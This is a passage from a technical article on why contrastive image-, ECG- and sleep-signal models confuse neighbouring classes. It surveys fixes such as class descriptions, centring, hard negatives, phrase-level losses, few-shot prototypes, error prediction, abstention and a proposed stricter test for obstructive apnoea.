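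If the space has room for this information, training must be failing to use it. Lo calculates that learning the correct pairing lowers the loss very little. Let r be the share of rival captions that contain the same words as the true one but pair them differently. When all other rivals are easy to reject, a model that ignores the pairing has a loss at most about r log 2 higher than one that gets it right. If one rival in 10,000 is of this kind, the difference is at most about 0.00007. A model that gets the pairing exactly backwards has a loss only slightly higher than one that ignores it, which may be why some models score below chance.

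Lo also measured how far apart 18 models place captions such as "a red car and a blue dog" and "a blue car and a red dog". A picture's match scores for the two captions can't differ by more than this distance. Both captions should stay close to a plain list of the same words, which limits how far apart they can be. In all the models, the distance was only 25 to 35% of this limit. One of CLIP's standard versions, for example, had a distance of 0.24 where 0.94 was possible. NegCLIP had the highest percentage, which fits the idea that models separate such captions when training rewards it.

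A geometric limit may remain for complicated sentences. Lo studied codes that build a sentence's vector by combining two parts, then combining the result with another such pair, and so on. In an idealised version, swapping two words changes the similarity by 2/2^D at depth D, which is 1, 0.5 and 0.25 at the first three levels. In simulations with 512 dimensions, only two levels stood out clearly from the noise. The limit applies to codes built in this way, and an encoder that stores some phrases whole could avoid it.

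## Ways to separate neighbouring concepts and to detect errors

Rewriting the text anchors is the easiest way to reduce confusion, because it needs no further training and often no labelled signals. Changing the training takes more work, and its side effects can be worse than the confusion.

### Descriptions, with random words as a control

Sachit Menon and Carl Vondrick asked the language model GPT-3 what features to look for in each class, then averaged over phrases such as "a waffle, which has a round shape". Roth, Kim and colleagues tested whether the meaning of the descriptions mattered by replacing them with random words and characters, such as "foot loud" (*Waffling around for Performance*, 2023). The table gives CLIP's average accuracy on eight image datasets.

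| Text added to the class name | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.3% |
| GPT-3's descriptions of the class | 58.6% |
| A random set of those descriptions, the same for every class | 58.2% |
| Random words and characters | 58.6% |
| The broad category, such as "bird" | 59.0% |
| Broad category, random words and GPT-3's descriptions | 60.2% |

On one version of CLIP, random words did as well as real descriptions. On two others, real descriptions did better by only 0.2 and 0.6 points. Averaging many phrases, as CLIP does with its 80 templates, probably explains most of the gain. Naming the broad category helped more, but about 60% of that improvement came from one dataset of satellite images. Random words remain a standard comparison, for example in *MultiModal Fine-tuning with Synthetic Captions* (2026).

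Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues (2024), in *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?*, removed the averaging effect by using descriptions that leave out the class name, such as "crispy brown crust" for apple pie. When they classified photographs of 200 bird species using only a language model's descriptions, without names, accuracy was 3.5%, compared with 0.5% for guessing. They then used the names to pick three candidates for each photograph and kept the descriptions that best separated those three. Accuracy rose to 41.5%, although a random pick from the three would already be right a third of the time when the right species was among them.

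Selecting descriptions this way requires labelled photographs. With names included in every phrase, five photographs per species raised accuracy on the birds from 51.7% to 54.0%, and 20 raised it to 55.8%. *Data Descriptions from Large Language Models with Influence Estimation* (2025) also attributes its gains to choosing informative descriptions rather than adding more text.

Brown plumage distinguishes a sparrow from a goldfinch, but a wren is also brown, so the sparrow's conical bill is a better clue for telling those two apart. In *Follow-Up Differential Descriptions*, Esfandiarpoor and Bach (2023) therefore had CLIP pick the ten most likely names for an image and a language model write contrasting captions for each pair of names. CLIP then used these captions to choose again among the ten. This needs no labelled images, but ten candidates make 45 pairs to describe, and covering every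 pair among 200 species would mean describing 19,900.

Using contrasting captions for all the classes instead of ordinary descriptions raised average accuracy on 12 datasets by 1.4 points for a small CLIP model and 2.4 points for a large one. Without satellite images, the large model's gain would also be 1.4 points. On those images, ordinary descriptions did worse than a single template (46.7% against 56.8%), and contrasting captions, at 60.6%, beat the template by less than four points.

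*Enhancing Visual Classification using Comparative Descriptors* (2024) finds likely neighbouring classes by comparing the embeddings of their names. This needs no images, but it can miss classes that look alike but have unrelated names.

### When descriptions need a correction to the scores

*Beyond Templates* (Baltzi, Spanos and colleagues, 2026) compared descriptions with satellite-specific templates, such as "an overhead image of a {class}", on 17 models and 12 satellite datasets. The descriptions did not consistently improve results until the researchers subtracted the average image embedding from every image's embedding, a step called centring.

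| Model | Templates | Descriptions | Templates, centred | Descriptions, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, large version | 66.4% | 63.7% | 66.7% | 68.5% |
| GeoRSCLIP, adapted to satellite images | 71.3% | 71.0% | 71.3% | 74.1% |

If m is the average image embedding, centring changes the score of class c to

(s − m) · t_c = s · t_c − m · t_c.

The last term is class c's average score over all the images. Centring therefore removes the advantage of an anchor that scores well on every image. Descriptions full of general phrases may be more likely to produce such anchors. Like the inverted softmax, centring needs a collection of signals and penalises a class that is common in that collection.

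### ZETA's evidence for and against a diagnosis

*Interpretable Multimodal Zero-Shot ECG Diagnosis via Structured Clinical Knowledge Alignment* (Tang, Pham and colleagues, 2025) describes ZETA, a method for electrocardiograms that replaces the name of each diagnosis with two lists of findings, one for the diagnosis and one against it. In first-degree heart block, for example, the signal from the heart's upper chambers to its lower ones is delayed. The list for this diagnosis includes a PR interval (the time that signal takes) above 200 milliseconds, and the list against it includes a PR interval below 200 milliseconds. Three language models each proposed five findings for and five against every diagnosis, and a doctor specialising in cardiology corrected the findings.

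ZETA scores the recording against each finding, averages the scores in each list, and compares the two averages. It uses D-BETA's encoders without further training. The table gives AUROCs. Its first four rows come from PTB-XL, and CPSC2018 and CSN are two other collections.

| Labels | D-BETA with names | ZETA, lists before review | ZETA, reviewed lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad diagnoses | 0.762 | 0.740 | 0.740 |
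| Detailed diagnoses | 0.759 | 0.796 | 0.810 |
| Wave shapes | 0.661 | 0.731 | 0.739 |
| Rhythms | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.902 |
| CPSC2018 | 0.801 | 0.818 | 0.781 |
| CSN | 0.763 | 0.792 | 0.724 |
| Average | 0.772 | 0.792 | 0.783 |

Tang and colleagues report an average of 0.772 for the reviewed lists, but their six scores average 0.783. The lists helped most with wave shapes, where plain names had done worst. The doctor's corrections improved three of the six scores and lowered two. Tang and colleagues suggest that the doctor removed repetitive sentences that had been helping the model. That would fit the averaging effect, but they don't report a test with random words.

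The method can also make results worse. With MERL's pair of encoders, it reduced the average from 0.753 to 0.639. On six common conditions in a separate test set, D-BETA averaged 0.968 with plain names and 0.905 with ZETA's lists. For atrial fibrillation, the AUROC fell from 0.982 to 0.775. Reports often name this condition, so its name alone may have worked better than a list of its features.

A list of findings lets a doctor see what the score depends on. Tang and colleagues showed two physicians 48 traces together with ZETA's findings. The physicians' accuracy was 86.2% when ZETA's answer was right and 87.3% when it was wrong, so they seem to have relied mainly on the trace. No physicians read the traces without the findings, so the study does not show whether the findings helped.

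For sleep recordings, one could describe obstructive apnoea as "airflow stops while the chest keeps moving" and contrast it with "airflow and chest movement both stop". But SleepLM's captions never mention the strength of chest movement, so its text encoder may represent these descriptions no more accurately than the name "obstructive apnoea".

### Hard negatives

Tang and colleagues attribute D-BETA's advantage over MERL to its training, which contrasted recordings with similar but wrong reports, known as hard negatives. For image models, researchers often create hard negatives by swapping words in a caption, so that the model has to choose between "a blue car and a red dog" and "a red car and a blue dog" for the same picture. Because both captions contain the same words, the model cannot reduce the loss by recognising the words alone.

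In *No Hard Negatives Required*, Pham and colleagues tested several models trained this way. In the first test below, the model chooses between a true caption and one with two items swapped. In the stricter version, the model must score two differently worded true captions higher than the false one.

| Model | Swap test | Stricter swap test | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 33% | 0.1% |
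| CLIP, small version | 62.7% | 45.7% | 63.3% |
| NegCLIP (hard negatives) | 75.3% | 53.4% | 55.7% |
| DAC-LLM (hard negatives) | 74.6% | 32.2% | 51.1% |
| CE-CLIP (hard negatives) | 74.9% | 34.3% | 40.4% |
| SigLIP | 65.8% | 48.0% | 76.1% |
| SigLIP, further training with its usual loss | 69.7% | 49.8% | 75.9% |
| C²LIP (noun phrases) | 73.1% | 55.2% | 73.5% |

All three hard-negative models did well on the first test, but two scored at chance on the stricter one. They had probably learned to spot the kind of false caption used in training.

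Much of NegCLIP's drop in accuracy on ImageNet could come from narrow training data rather than from hard negatives. Its further training used COCO, a fairly small set of captioned photographs. FineCLIP, which trained on COCO to match image regions with text, scored almost the same on ImageNet (55.8%).

A hard negative for separating sibling classes would be a caption that names the sibling. This suits pairs that the training texts already name, such as central apnoea and hypopnoea. Using it for obstructive apnoea would require adding that name to the captions, so the concept would no longer be unnamed.

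### Aligning noun phrases

C²LIP, the model that Pham and colleagues propose, learns from ordinary captions. A long caption usually identifies its picture by its words alone, whereas "a red couch" is harder, because other pictures in the batch may show a couch and something else that is red. Training adds two losses to SigLIP's usual one:

1. A language tool finds the noun phrases in each caption, such as "a black sweater" and "a green tablecloth".
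2. The text encoder reads the whole caption. Pooling its outputs for the words of phrase j gives a phrase embedding p_j.
3. The phrase loss applies SigLIP's loss to every pairing of an image embedding s_i with a phrase in the batch:

   L_phrase = (1/K) Σ_i Σ_j log [ 1 + exp( −z_ij (s_i · p_j / T + b) ) ],

   where K is the number of phrases, and z_ij is +1 if phrase j comes from the caption of image i and −1 otherwise. One image can therefore have several correct phrases.
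4. The image encoder also has a vector for each patch of the picture. For each phrase, the program takes a weighted average of these vectors, giving more weight to patches that match the phrase. For "a black sweater", most of the weight should fall on the sweater.
5. The attention loss, L_attention, repeats the calculation in step 3 with this phrase-specific average in place of s_i.
6. The total loss is L_SigLIP + L_phrase + 0.01 L_attention.

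The attention step adds no weights to the model and does not change how it later classifies inputs. Because the attention loss acts on separate patches, it can train the encoder to link each colour to its object before it merges the patches into one vector.

The phrase loss produced most of the improvement. On the full set of caption tests, SigLIP with further ordinary training averaged 81.7%. Adding the phrase loss raised this to 85.3%, and adding the attention loss as well raised it to 85.6%. With the new losses, the model scored 2.4 points lower on ImageNet than with the same further training alone. Pham and colleagues attribute this drop to a shift towards representing whole scenes, whereas doing well on ImageNet depends on attention to the main object.

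These tests involve changed words and attributes, so they do not show whether C²LIP would confuse fewer sibling classes. Short phrases could also create more false mismatches like the one between the two stop-sign photographs, because "a dog" fits every picture of a dog in the batch.

### A few labelled examples

Labelled signals show where a class really lies in the shared space. Stevens and colleagues averaged the embeddings of one or five images per class and used the result in place of the text anchor. This allows a direct comparison on the same classes:

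| Model and test | Name only | One image per class | Five images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioCLIP, 525 birds | 72.1% | 71.8% | 90.0% |
| BioCLIP, PlantNet plants | 91.4% | 64.5% | 85.6% |
| BioCLIP, PlantVillage plant diseases | 24.4% | 58.8% | 80.9% |
| BioCLIP, average of ten tests | 39.4% | 50.3% | 68.8% |
| CLIP, 400 rare species | 31.8% | 28.5% | 46.0% |

BioCLIP identified the PlantNet plants more accurately from their names than from five example images, probably because it could use what it had learned from captions. Those captions name organisms but not their diseases, and BioCLIP identified diseases far better from a single image than from the name. A single image can be untypical of its class, which may be why CLIP did worse with one image than with the name on the rare species.

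Some methods combine class names with labelled examples instead of relying on one or the other, but their results vary widely. *BiomedAP* (2026) reports average accuracy over 11 medical image datasets for BiomedCLIP, a biomedical image–text model. Without labels, BiomedCLIP reached 42.1% with the names in a basic prompt and 56.0% when several prompts were averaged. CLIP-Adapter, an older method, reached 47.8% with 16 labelled images per class. BiomedAP, which learns prompts from the labelled images, reached 63.6% with one image per class and 75.1% with 16. Since averaging prompts beat CLIP-Adapter without using any labels, better wording is worth trying before collecting them.

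Labels for familiar classes can also reduce the model's tendency to choose familiar names. The usual correction subtracts a constant γ from the score of every class the model trained on. Without this correction, the model may hardly ever recognise a new class, as in the animal test of Chao and colleagues, but if γ is very large, it never chooses a familiar one. One can choose γ without examples of the new classes by hiding some familiar classes during training and tuning γ on those.

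### Predicting which answers are wrong

ViLU, by Lafon and colleagues, leaves the zero-shot answer as it is and estimates the probability that it is wrong. A small network receives three vectors:

- the image embedding;
- the text embedding of the name that the model chose;
- a weighted mixture of the embeddings of all the candidate names, with weights that depend on the image.

The mixture tells the network what else the image could have been, such as an American Eskimo dog instead of a Siberian husky.

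Lafon and colleagues ran CLIP on labelled images, marked each answer right or wrong, and trained a network to predict these marks. Wrong answers are often the minority, so the loss multiplies their weight by log(1 + right/wrong), with right and wrong answers counted over each batch. If CLIP gets 90% of a batch right, each error counts 2.3 times as much as a correct answer.

A simple way to detect errors is to distrust answers with a low softmax probability. On ImageNet, this method separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.808, while ViLU reached 0.895. On a flower dataset, ViLU raised the AUROC from 0.866 to 0.987. Across 13 datasets, it cut the average false-positive rate from 70.6% to 29.9%, at a threshold that gives 95% true positives.

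On ImageNet, a version that used only the image embedding had an AUROC of 0.787, below that of the plain softmax share. Adding the chosen name raised this to 0.888, and the mixture of candidates added less than a point. On web captions, where the candidates change from batch to batch, the mixture raised the AUROC more, from 0.889 to 0.952.

ViLU's main drawback is that it needs labelled examples from the task itself, so it offers little for concepts that have no labels. When Lafon and colleagues trained it on 12 million web captions and applied it to 12 other datasets, its average false-positive rate was 68.6%, compared with 70.5% for the softmax share, and it did worse than the softmax share on four of the datasets.

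ViLU needed labels for 2.5% of the ImageNet data to beat the softmax share. That is about 32 images per class if the percentage refers to the 1.28 million training images. A user with that many labels could train a linear classifier on the same embeddings and correct many of the errors directly.

### Abstaining, or giving a broader answer

A model that can estimate how likely it is to be wrong can decline to answer when that risk is high. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 recordings right. If it abstains on 40, including 25 of the 30 it would get wrong, it answers the other 60 with five errors, an accuracy of 92%. A person must then review the 40 it left unanswered, 15 of which it would have got right.

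Often the model's scores point to a group of related concepts but don't settle which one applies. Suppose the softmax shares are 48% for obstructive apnoea, 44% for central apnoea, 5% for mixed apnoea and 3% for no event. No single label is convincing, but the three types of apnoea total 97%. The system can report an apnoea of uncertain type, and a technician can check the chest and belly belts.

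Adding up the shares for the specific names is safer than scoring the broad name directly, since SensorLM did worse on categories such as "water sports" than on individual activities. Either way, the shares depend on the softmax temperature, so a 90% cut-off means little until someone has checked it against labelled recordings.

Broader answers reduce serious mistakes but give less detail. Training a classifier to avoid serious mistakes can also make it choose the exact class correctly less often. According to Stevens and colleagues, this happened when Bertinetto and colleagues made an image classifier's errors less severe by building the hierarchy of classes into its loss.

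Conformal prediction returns a list of possible names, using labelled examples to set a cut-off so that the list includes the right name with a chosen probability, such as 90%. *Full Conformal Adaptation of Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies it to medical image–text models. The guarantee holds only on average over cases like the labelled ones, so a cut-off set with examples of central apnoea and hypopnoea would carry no guarantee for obstructive apnoea.

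### A test that would expose confusion

SleepLM and obstructive apnoea make a good example, because Xu and colleagues have released the captioning program and kept the Wisconsin recordings out of training. A stricter test could go as follows:

1. **Check the training texts.** Search every caption for "obstructive", its abbreviations and paraphrases such as "blocked airway". Run the captioning program on recordings that scorers marked as obstructive apnoea, and publish the captions it gives them.
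2. **Choose siblings as negatives.** Take 200 Wisconsin recordings each of obstructive apnoea, central apnoea, hypopnoea and no event. Each event should fit within its 30 seconds and be the only one there, and two scorers should agree on its type.
3. **Let all the names compete.** For every recording, the model chooses among the four names. The captions used "central apnoea" and "hypopnoea", so this also tests the pull towards familiar names. Each name gets the same number of phrasings.
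4. **Fix the settings first.** Set the cut-off for abstaining on named events, using people who are not in the test. To choose γ, train a small second model whose captions leave out "hypopnoea", and tune γ on that event. Publish both values before scoring any test recordings.
5. **Add two comparisons.** Repeat the test with a made-up word in place of "obstructive". Then train a linear classifier on the same signal embeddings, using 20 labelled recordings of each type from other people.

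The numbers below are invented, but they show a failure that the original test could not reveal:

| True event | Answered obstructive | Answered central | Answered hypopnoea | Answered no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstructive apnoea | 40 | 130 | 20 | 10 |
| Central apnoea | 30 | 150 | 10 | 10 |
| Hypopnoea | 10 | 10 | 150 | 30 |
| No event | 0 | 2 | 18 | 180 |

This model detects an event of some type in 95% of the obstructive recordings and labels 90% of the quiet ones correctly. But it identifies the correct type for only 20% of the obstructive recordings. Among recordings that it labels either obstructive or central, it labels 24% of the obstructive ones and 83% of the central ones correctly, a balanced accuracy of 53%. With 200 recordings per type, the sampling error on each percentage is at most about 3.5 points, but it is larger if many recordings come from the same people.

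The linear classifier's accuracy then helps show what to fix. If it separates obstructive from central apnoea with a balanced accuracy of 85%, the signal embeddings distinguish the two and the anchor is in the wrong place, so better descriptions or a few labelled recordings could help. If it also scores about 53%, even when trained on more labelled recordings, the signal encoder probably doesn't preserve the difference and would need further training on recordings that show how the two apnoeas differ.
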